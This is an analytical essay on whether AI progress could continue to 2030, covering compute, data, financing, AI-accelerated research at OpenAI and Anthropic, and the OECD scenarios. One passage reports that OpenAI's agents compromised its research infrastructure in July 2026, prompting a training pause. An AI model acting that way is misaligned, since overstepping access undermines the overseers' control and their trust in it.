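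Bengio and colleagues estimate that chip supply could support 100,000 times GPT-4's compute. That is more than twice the central estimate in the study they cite, which is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 45,000 times GPT-4's compute. The study's estimate is enough for compute to grow fourfold a year to 2030, but not fivefold.

The 2026 Report does mention some difficulties. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so one started in 2028 will contribute little or nothing by 2030. Component shortages also sometimes delay production, although two of the three supporting citations seem to be mistakes. Judging by their titles, one is about sign-language datasets and the other about carbon policy for Chinese data centres.

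A bigger problem is that new computing power is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so leading developers need a larger share of the world's chips each year to keep up fivefold growth. Bengio and colleagues regard taking a larger share as a near-term solution, and cite the 2024 study's estimate that a single company owns 10% to 40% of the chips in AI data centres.

OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so it has room to expand, but Epoch AI illustrates how quickly that room could disappear. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

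Training also competes with paying customers for chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand and that subscribers were running into usage limits and outages. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. A company this short of chips can use more of them to train its next model only by turning away customers whose payments would help fund it.

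### Data and latency

Sevilla and others estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. The largest known training datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. The usual rule for dividing compute between model size and data is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 500 trillion tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Web text would therefore support less than half of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run.

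Developers could reach this limit well before 2030. If datasets keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate given in section 1.3, they will go from 15 trillion tokens to 500 trillion in less than four years, by about 2028.

Bengio and colleagues give a far lower limit, estimating that the public internet has about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. They write that training datasets are approaching this amount, although the largest were already above it in 2024. The limit depends heavily on what counts as high quality. The makers of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, discarded about 85% of the original text. Discarding the same share would leave 75 trillion of the 500 trillion tokens, so 10 trillion seems too low unless developers are much more selective.

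Developers could get around the shortage by training on images and video. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Sevilla and others guessed that an image or a second of video is worth about 22 tokens of text, which would add around 400 trillion tokens in total. But they thought anything from 2 to 290 tokens was possible, which helps explain why the top of their range for data is more than 3,000 times the bottom. It is unclear how much a model would learn about reasoning from video. Bengio and colleagues note that a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph.

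The other workaround is synthetic data, which AI models generate. A model might write a thousand solutions to a programming problem. Software then tests them, and the developer trains the next model on those that work. This has worked in mathematics and programming. Creative writing and strategic planning have no such test, and a model that learns from another's unchecked mistakes may add more of its own, a process known as model collapse. Researchers are trying to train separate models to do the checking, but Bengio and colleagues describe this approach as largely theoretical.

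Synthetic data also takes a lot of computation to produce. Sevilla and others estimated that generating enough of it to train a model with ten times the generator's training compute would take about as much computation as the training itself. A developer with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in total would have only about half of that left for training. Using more synthetic data would therefore increase demand for power and chips. The researchers left synthetic data out of their estimates because the evidence on it was still mixed.

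Latency is a more distant limit. A model learns from data in batches and must finish one before starting the next. Developers can use more chips to process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, larger batches add little to what the model learns. After that, a bigger run needs more batches in sequence, and each takes a minimum amount of time however many chips the developer has. The study put this limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, at least 15 times the size of the run it considered feasible.

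### Money

Sevilla and others call a training run technically feasible if suppliers could provide the power, chips and data for it, given orders placed in time. They don't predict that anyone will place those orders. They estimate that the computers for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but largely leave out who would pay for them.

Spending on the largest training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year when Sevilla and others wrote. At that rate, the computing cost of a leading run would rise from about $500 million at the end of 2025 to $10 billion by early 2029 and almost $50 billion by the end of 2030. The top of the 2026 Report's range for the next generation is $10 billion.

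This is only the cost of using the computers during training. Someone has to build the data centre first, and the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion for its 1.1 GW. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At these prices, building the 4 to 16 GW in the 2026 Report would cost about $130 billion to $800 billion, although the owner could use the computers for other work before and after the training run.

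The 2026 Report gives two reasons why revenue may be too low to justify this investment: consumers' trust in AI is low on average, and many businesses are struggling to put it to use. If companies cut their spending sharply, training compute would stop growing fivefold a year, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

In 2026, the revenue did arrive, at least for the leading companies. Sevilla and others had suggested two years earlier that investors might be convinced if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. (This counts all of a company's products instead of a single model, so it isn't quite the same test.)

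Spending has risen too. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP. It also reports that US investment in data centres, computer hardware and networking doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

The big technology companies used to pay for most of this investment out of their profits. But in June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Further growth in spending would then depend on savings, borrowing or issuing new shares.

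Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. TPUs account for $34.5 billion of the debt. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The remaining $4.5 billion lacks this protection and carries an interest rate of 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gives similar support for another $15.2 billion of debt for five data centres.

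Epoch AI concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate limit on compute. This is convincing for the next year or two, but Broadcom and Google are guaranteeing the debts of Anthropic, a customer whose growth they profit from. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss its payments just as its guarantors' own AI businesses weakened, and lenders would become more cautious about the whole industry.

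The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. Its report on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI computing power, cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, which could cost nearly $7 trillion to meet. Both views could be right for different companies, since a smaller firm without Broadcom or Google behind it would have to borrow on worse terms.

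Growth will be harder to sustain once the leading developers already use most of the world's AI chips, because they can then grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that growing fourfold a year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, even with chips getting cheaper for the same performance. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% to 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

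If it doesn't happen, compute will still grow, but more slowly. Spending a constant $1 trillion a year would keep adding chips to the world's stock, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

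## Could AI-assisted research speed progress beyond the trend?

AI could speed progress beyond the trend by helping with AI research. Better AI would find better algorithms sooner, those algorithms would produce still better AI, and each round could take less time than the last. Bengio and colleagues write that decades of progress could then happen in years, and the OECD's "progress accelerates" scenario relies partly on this feedback loop. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies, but it is much less clear that the speed-up will keep growing.

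### When the loop accelerates

Faster research doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if each gain in AI's abilities speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next gain.

Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, and each doubling makes research 50% faster but the next doubling takes 20% more work. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.2/1.5, or 9.6 months, and the third takes 7.7 months. Five doublings take about 40 months instead of 60. If instead each doubling makes research 20% faster and the next takes 50% more work, each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, and five take more than eight years. AI speeds up research in both cases, but in the second it only makes progress slow down less than it otherwise would.

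If the first pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. That is impossible, so something the formula leaves out would have to stop the pattern.

The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. A researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. A simple model makes the pace of research proportional to √(L × C), where L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments. If AI makes labour 50% more productive and compute stays the same, research speeds up by only 22%. In the first example, the second doubling would then take 11.8 months instead of 9.6, and the acceleration would be barely noticeable.

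Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. This strengthens the objection, because small experiments could miss the most valuable ideas. But AI can help researchers choose better experiments and catch bugs before they waste a run. The supply of chips is also growing, although the trend already included that growth.

### The evidence in the 2026 Report

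Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general but don't specialise in AI.

The forecasters' (presumably the superforecasters', since the experts started at 20%) estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. They still thought the acceleration was unlikely, which makes sense if they expected experiments or other bottlenecks to slow progress. But this was a pilot study, and its percentages are better evidence of disagreement than of the true probability.

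The 2026 Report also cites a benchmark of AI research engineering on which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) beat people at two-hour tasks but succeeded less often than people at eight-hour ones. The Report cautions that the benchmark leaves out much of what makes real research slow, such as vague goals and the long time it can take to learn whether a new algorithm has helped.

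Trials of AI coding assistants have had conflicting results. Two found that developers worked 26% and 30% faster with an assistant, but another, run by METR in 2025, found that 16 experienced developers worked about 20% slower on open-source projects they already knew well. These results may all be correct for the people and tasks involved, since experts have less to gain from suggestions and can lose time checking them. METR's developers believed AI had made them faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers how much AI helps them.

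These trials can't settle whether AI research will accelerate. Writing code is only part of research, and the assistants tested were much weaker than the agents companies used in late 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

The companies have since published data on their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. However, an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and an agent can run that long without producing anything useful.

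People still directed much of the work. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had much more compute, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

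OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time.

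The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. They probably keep some work for themselves because they expect agents to fail at it, which would make the figure too high as a measure of all research. But they may also delegate harder work as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23% would understate the progress.

OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which would become the main bottlenecks. It also names compute as a limit. Safety problems can also interrupt the loop. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it placed further restrictions on one class of models, and the computing power used to train and experiment with them fell by 59% in a week. About 85%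 of the lost computing use moved to other models, so the restrictions mostly redirected the research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same September, instead estimated how much of the company's research AI was doing. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Its model Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

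By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

The index's obvious weakness is that Claude graded its own role. Work that leaves a detailed record, such as code, may also have been easier to judge than a conversation that changed a project's direction. Even a perfect index wouldn't measure how fast research progresses. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks but researchers still spent most of their time waiting for experiments, progress might barely speed up.

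Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This matters because people must still choose the experiments if AI can only follow instructions.

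### Has progress already doubled?

The most direct attempt to measure the effect on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

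The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Scores on Epoch AI's own dashboard have risen linearly, which also suggests that any acceleration across the industry has been smaller than at Anthropic.

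METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

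A doubling of pace could have causes other than AI automating research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline already includes that acceleration, so it can't explain the newer one, but another improvement in training methods might.

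Multiplying the two accelerations, 1.9 and METR's industry-wide figure of 1.4, gives about 2.7 times the pace of 2022 to 2024. That is close to the threefold speed that superforecasters in the pilot study gave an 8% chance. The comparison is rough because the pilot study's baseline began in 2018 and the faster pace would have to last two years. Much of the increase came from reasoning models, so progress could reach the threefold pace without much help from the feedback loop.

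Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, it told the public that AI had not yet accelerated its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A factor of two matters because a doubling caused by AI is an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and METR thinks the company's July models had plausibly crossed it already (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

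### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Labour and experiments contribute equally in Cotra's formula, as in the square-root model above, so labour would need to become four to nine times as productive.

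That would be enough only at the start, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, and AI then has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the required speed-up today at around tenfold, meaning that each researcher would do ten days of work in one. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them.

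Estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double progress also vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around fivefold. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which Redwood Research takes to mean about fortyfold. Most of this gap could come from different views about how much experiments limit research. If algorithms had to improve 2.5 times as fast, a fortyfold requirement would mean, in Cotra's formula, that labour counted for about a quarter of research and compute for three-quarters. If progress has doubled with a labour speed-up of around tenfold, chips limit research less than Anthropic assumed.

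Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, on which AI is easiest to train and test. According to Globaia's summary, METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

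The International AI Safety Report describes a dramatic acceleration by 2030 from AI-assisted research as plausible, but lists two major uncertainties. Researchers don't know how much human oversight automated research will need, or whether waiting for results from large experiments will slow it down.

Measuring again in a year could help to resolve both. If AI then leads much more than 26% of Anthropic's research but progress is still only twice as fast as before, experiments or the remaining human work are probably holding it back. If progress is much more than twice as fast and growth in compute has not sped up, the feedback loop will be the more likely explanation.

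## How were the four scenarios built?

The four scenarios are expert judgements informed by published research. A team at the OECD reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists, drafted the scenarios and revised them after a wider group commented. The team used estimates of computing power, efficiency and spending to judge which futures were plausible, but did not calculate AI ability from those estimates.

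### The method

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, a panel of specialists from inside and outside government, developed the plans for the work. In March 2025, according to the OECD (2025), the group planned to explore how AI's capabilities might develop and then use the results to discuss the effects on particular sectors, with smaller teams of experts leading the work.

Hobbs and colleagues used research available up to October 2025 to identify the main uncertainties. These included whether bigger training runs would keep producing more useful models, and whether models trained to reason about mathematics and code would get better at anything else. Another was continual learning, the ability to keep building up knowledge and skills after release. Current systems mostly make up for its absence by storing notes and searching them later.

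The nine interviewees were specialists in computer science or robotics from North America, South America, Asia and Europe. The team asked them how well the best AI systems would perform in 2030, what those systems would still fail at, how much human help the systems would need, and what they themselves were most uncertain about. The team also requested evidence on both sides and asked whether different abilities would improve together and when, if ever, AI would outperform people at most things with little or no human input.

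The interviewees expected faster progress in mathematics, programming and digital assistants than in robotics, creativity, long-term planning and open-ended social tasks. They were unsure whether developers could fix AI's poor memory by extending current methods. They also disagreed about whether a system that learns from correlations could ever understand cause and effect in the physical world.

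The team used four standard foresight techniques to turn this material into scenarios. They analysed trends, looked for early signs of new developments (horizon scanning), mapped the forces that could speed AI up or slow it down (driver mapping) and considered which advances might have to come before others (technology road mapping). They don't show the intermediate results, so readers can't trace how a particular uncertainty shaped a particular scenario.

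The team also extended past trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, assuming a different future trend in each scenario. This made the scenarios more concrete, but Hobbs and colleagues describe these projections as one input among many. The Expert Group then reviewed the scenarios, and the team refined them in response.

### The capability indicators

Each scenario has a score on each of the OECD's nine capability indicators, which are scales that compare AI with human abilities. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The scales run from level 1, which covers problems AI has already solved, such as finding information with a search engine, to level 5, where AI would reproduce every aspect of the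 human ability. The OECD rates AI at the highest level where its performance is robust and reliable, so one impressive demonstration doesn't raise the rating.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
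| Metacognition and critical thinking (checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation (handling objects) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence (acting independently in the physical world) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The 2030 scores are hypothetical, and Hobbs and colleagues give no rule for assigning them. "Progress stalls" and "progress slows" have the same score on five of the nine scales. On those five, AI still improves in the "progress slows" scenario, but by less than a full level.

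The levels mark differences in kind, so the steps between them aren't equal. Moving from 2 to 3 in vision may be much easier than moving from 4 to 5 in creativity, and an average of the nine scores would mean very little. The unequal steps also make it hard to check the scores against the interviews. The interviewees expected metacognition to improve relatively slowly and language quickly, yet in "progress continues" metacognition rises two levels and language only one. That could be a mistake, or the steps on the language scale could be larger.

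The OECD rated the best performance it could find among language models, robots and more specialised systems, so a column of scores doesn't describe a single machine. The system with the best language score, for example, may have no body. Experts used their own judgement where no good test existed, as in much of social interaction and creativity. The OECD published the indicators as a beta version and acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

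The starting scores were also about a year old when the team finished gathering evidence. The OECD settled them in November 2024, but Hobbs and colleagues label the differences as changes "from 2025". Their "progress stalls" scenario, in which AI stays at its 2025 level, therefore uses scores from late 2024. Over the following year, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. If that progress would have raised any of the scores, the table understates the starting point of all four scenarios.

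### Progress stalls

In this scenario, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025, although companies have made it easier to use and built it into more products. It can do some university-level mathematics and many short, well-defined tasks. It still loses track during longer tasks and can't take part smoothly in group conversations. Robots handle simple tasks in tightly controlled settings and need extensive training and testing for anything more complex.

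Progress could stop because larger models and more reasoning training no longer bring gains, or because developers run short of computing power, data or money. No invention as important as the transformer makes up for this. Public caution or government policy could also halt development. Hobbs and colleagues compare this scenario to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag increases so steeply above that speed that faster passenger aircraft were impractical. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 suggests that AI could reach a similar practical limit.

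In favour of the scenario, the team cites signs that scaling already brings smaller gains than developers expected, and the history of AI "winters", when progress stalled. But they also argue that researchers will probably discover some useful algorithms in five years, and that even disappointing gains from scaling would still bring some improvement. These objections are strong because the scenario allows for almost no improvement. A collapse in funding would weaken the argument about scaling, but researchers could still look for better algorithms on the computers they already had.

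### Progress slows

If progress slows, AI in 2030 can complete well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days, and it usually finishes them much faster. It reasons like a researcher in mathematics and science and only occasionally makes up facts. It remembers key information but struggles to learn new skills after release, so companies give it extra training for particular jobs. It can hold a fluent conversation with one person and manage simple exchanges with several. Robots still work mostly in places like laboratories and warehouses, but they do more varied work there.

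In this scenario, deep learning (the training of large neural networks, on which current AI is based) has matured, and researchers have found most of the easy improvements. Smaller gains make investors less willing to pay for bigger training runs, which slows progress further. The historical comparison is antibiotics. Researchers discovered many between the 1940s and 1960s, but found new ones more slowly once they had exhausted the existing methods.

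Cost is one of the main arguments for a slowdown. Each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and few investors could pay for many more increases of that size. The spread of AI-generated text online could also slow progress by making web data less useful for training.

On the other side, Hobbs and colleagues point out that the five US companies with the highest capital spending were expected to spend $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the companies expect further scaling to pay off. But, as the team acknowledges, the companies may need many of the new data centres just to serve existing customers. The team also argues that, given past rates of innovation, it is reasonable to expect another advance on the scale of the transformer within five years. This is less convincing, because its only recent examples are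 the transformer and reasoning models, and two cases are too few to predict when a third will come.

### Progress continues

In this scenario, progress between 2025 and 2030 is as remarkable as it was between 2020 and 2025. AI outperforms professionals at structured reasoning in many fields and completes month-long digital projects quickly and with high reliability. Its learning is still not fully automatic, but developers come close by combining databases of key facts, regular retraining and the ability to consider very large amounts of text at once. Some robots work outside factories and warehouses, including in jobs that involve dealing with people.

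Progress could continue because larger training runs and reasoning training keep working, or because new algorithms take over as its main source. Hobbs and colleagues compare such continued progress to Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. However, AI ability has no simple measure like the one chip makers could track.

Scaling has produced reliable gains over many orders of magnitude, which is the best evidence for this scenario. Methods for improving reasoning, memory and the use of software tools are also newer than pretraining and may have more room to improve. The main argument against the scenario is that weaknesses in learning, self-correction and creativity could persist even if researchers try new methods.

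The "progress continues" scenario requires developers to overcome many weaknesses that remained in 2025, so it is a less safe default than its name may suggest.

### Progress accelerates

In the fastest scenario, AI can perform almost any professional task that people do on a computer, however long or complicated. It learns new skills on the job, chooses how to pursue broad goals and revises them when circumstances change. Robots can do complex work in many industries but still mostly lag behind people, unless developers built them for that role.

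Scaling, new breakthroughs and AI's own contributions to research would combine to produce this. The chosen precedent is DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an accelerating rate between 2000 and 2020 because new technologies replaced older ones. This supports the idea that breakthroughs can speed up a trend, but it is weaker support for a feedback loop, because cheaper sequencing did not itself produce the next sequencing machine.

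Hobbs and colleagues note that AI has already improved some of the algorithms used to develop AI. It also produces training data for reasoning and could help researchers test ideas faster. They cite three reasons to doubt that AI progress will accelerate: the trial in which coding assistants slowed down experienced programmers, AI's limited ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and shortages of energy and compute for experiments. The shortages are now a more serious objection than the trial, which tested much older tools.

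### The eight variants

The main scenarios assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly the same rates relative to each other. But robots could, for instance, improve suddenly while memory does not, so Hobbs and colleagues give two variants of each scenario.

| Variant | Main scenario | Scores that differ from the main scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving 3 instead of 2 | Reasoning training works for tasks such as coding and mathematics but doesn't carry over to others |
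| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition 3 instead of 2 | AI gets better at checking its work and can do simple computer tasks alone |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 3 instead of 2 | Robots cope with clutter, distractions and changes in lighting or weather |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction 2 instead of 3 | AI can analyse a social situation in writing but struggles to take part in one |
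| Forgetful AI | Continues | Knowledge, learning and memory 3 instead of 4; problem solving 3 instead of 4; social interaction 2 instead of 3 | AI does complex work but can't durably learn anything new from it |
| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision 3 instead of 4; physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 2 instead of 3 | AI advances rapidly on computers but hardly at all in the physical world |
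| Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) | Accelerates | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 5 instead of 4 | Robots catch up, and AI at least matches people on all nine scales |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Above 5 on seven scales; physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 5 instead of 4 | AI exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks |

Forgetful AI is an example of one weakness causing others. An assistant that forgets what a colleague told it last week will have trouble maintaining a working relationship or solving a problem that depends on that conversation. The nine abilities are therefore not independent, and a forecaster can't safely change one score without reconsidering the others.

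Hobbs and colleagues call AGI and Superintelligence speculative. Superintelligence also goes beyond what the indicators can measure, since the scales end at 5. AI might exceed people by doing familiar tasks faster and more accurately, or by doing tasks that no person can do. The OECD has suggested that it may extend the scales to cover abilities that no person has.

The variants matter for planning because a government might worry most about office jobs under Digital-Only AI, while Simple Robots could affect warehouse workers sooner. But even 12 descriptions don't cover every plausible future. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which would not fit neatly into any of the four main scenarios.

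### Why the inputs don't produce a score

Hobbs and colleagues use the projections for compute, efficiency and spending to argue for or against a scenario's plausibility. The estimate that developers could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute supports "progress continues", and past gains in efficiency count against "progress slows". Halving the compute estimate would have weakened the case for "progress continues", but it would not have automatically lowered that scenario's problem-solving score from 4, because no equation links the two.

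The same inputs can also fit very different scores. Compute might grow at its current rate in both "progress continues" and "progress accelerates", and algorithmic breakthroughs and AI's help with research would account for the difference.

A numerical link from compute to levels on the nine scales would have to go through prediction error and then test scores. The last step, from test scores to levels, isn't possible for much of the range that matters, because the higher levels often have no adequate tests and depend on experts' estimates. The OECD planned to start developing some of the missing tests in 2027.

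Expert judgement can include factors nobody knows how to measure, such as the chance of a new kind of memory. But another team could read the same evidence and choose different scores, and no calculation would show which team was right.

### What the 2026 Report left out

Bengio and colleagues reduce each scenario to a short description of AI in 2030, a pathway and the historical comparison. They leave out the indicator scores, the eight variants and the arguments for and against each scenario. They refer readers to the OECD paper for the full analysis, but readers of section 1.3 alone won't learn that the case against a complete stall is fairly strong, or that AI might become expert at programming but have a very poor memory.

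The condensed versions also compare AI in "progress continues" to an "expert collaborator" and AI in "progress accelerates" to a "human-level remote worker", which the originals don't do. These phrases are easier to remember than nine scores, but they make AI's abilities sound more even. A human expert who could manage a month-long project would normally also remember what happened during it. The condensed version of "progress continues" also omits the claim that AI completes such projects with high reliability, which is one of the most demanding parts of the original.

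The condensed pathways, which cover technology, resources and investment, also omit policy and public attitudes. This is surprising in a report for governments. In the OECD paper, every scenario could result partly from policy, deliberate or accidental, and from how willing the public is to adopt AI. Bengio and colleagues may have wanted to avoid appearing to make recommendations. But leaving these causes out makes AI progress seem like something governments can only prepare for, when they could also influence it.

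The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives social factors a larger role. Its five scenarios fall into three groups, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Within those groups, the scenarios differ on other uncertainties, such as how widely people adopt AI, how it affects jobs and whether countries cooperate. No group has progress stalling, so the OECD's scenarios cover a wider range at the pessimistic end.

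### How independent are the scenarios?

Seven of the nine interviewees also helped guide the 2026 Report. Bengio chaired it, and Álvaro Soto, Fredrik Heintz, Gopal Ramchurn, Nick Jennings, Stuart Russell and Susan Leavy were senior advisers. Of the other two, Jonas Sandbrink works at the UK AI Security Institute, which supplied part of the 2026 Report's secretariat, and Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has no such connection.

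The two organisations had other links. Hobbs and colleagues thank five people who worked on the 2026 Report, including both lead writers, for discussions and input. They also thank Audrey Plonk, an OECD official, for strategic direction. In July 2025, the UK government listed Plonk as the OECD's nominee to the 2026 Report's advisory panel.

This overlap means the OECD paper's agreement with the 2026 Report is not independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the scenarios wrong. If Bengio and the senior advisers shared a blind spot, it could have entered the scenarios through the interviews and then returned to the 2026 Report as if it were outside evidence.

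The choice of interviewees may have left other gaps. All nine worked at universities or the AI Security Institute, so none had an AI company's commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, but they may have lacked access to unpublished results. The team chose them for their knowledge of computer science and robotics, but several of the pathways depend on investors, voters and governments, and an economist or political scientist might have judged those parts better. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting that AI will soon transform productivity, was a senior adviser to the 2026 Report but was not interviewed.

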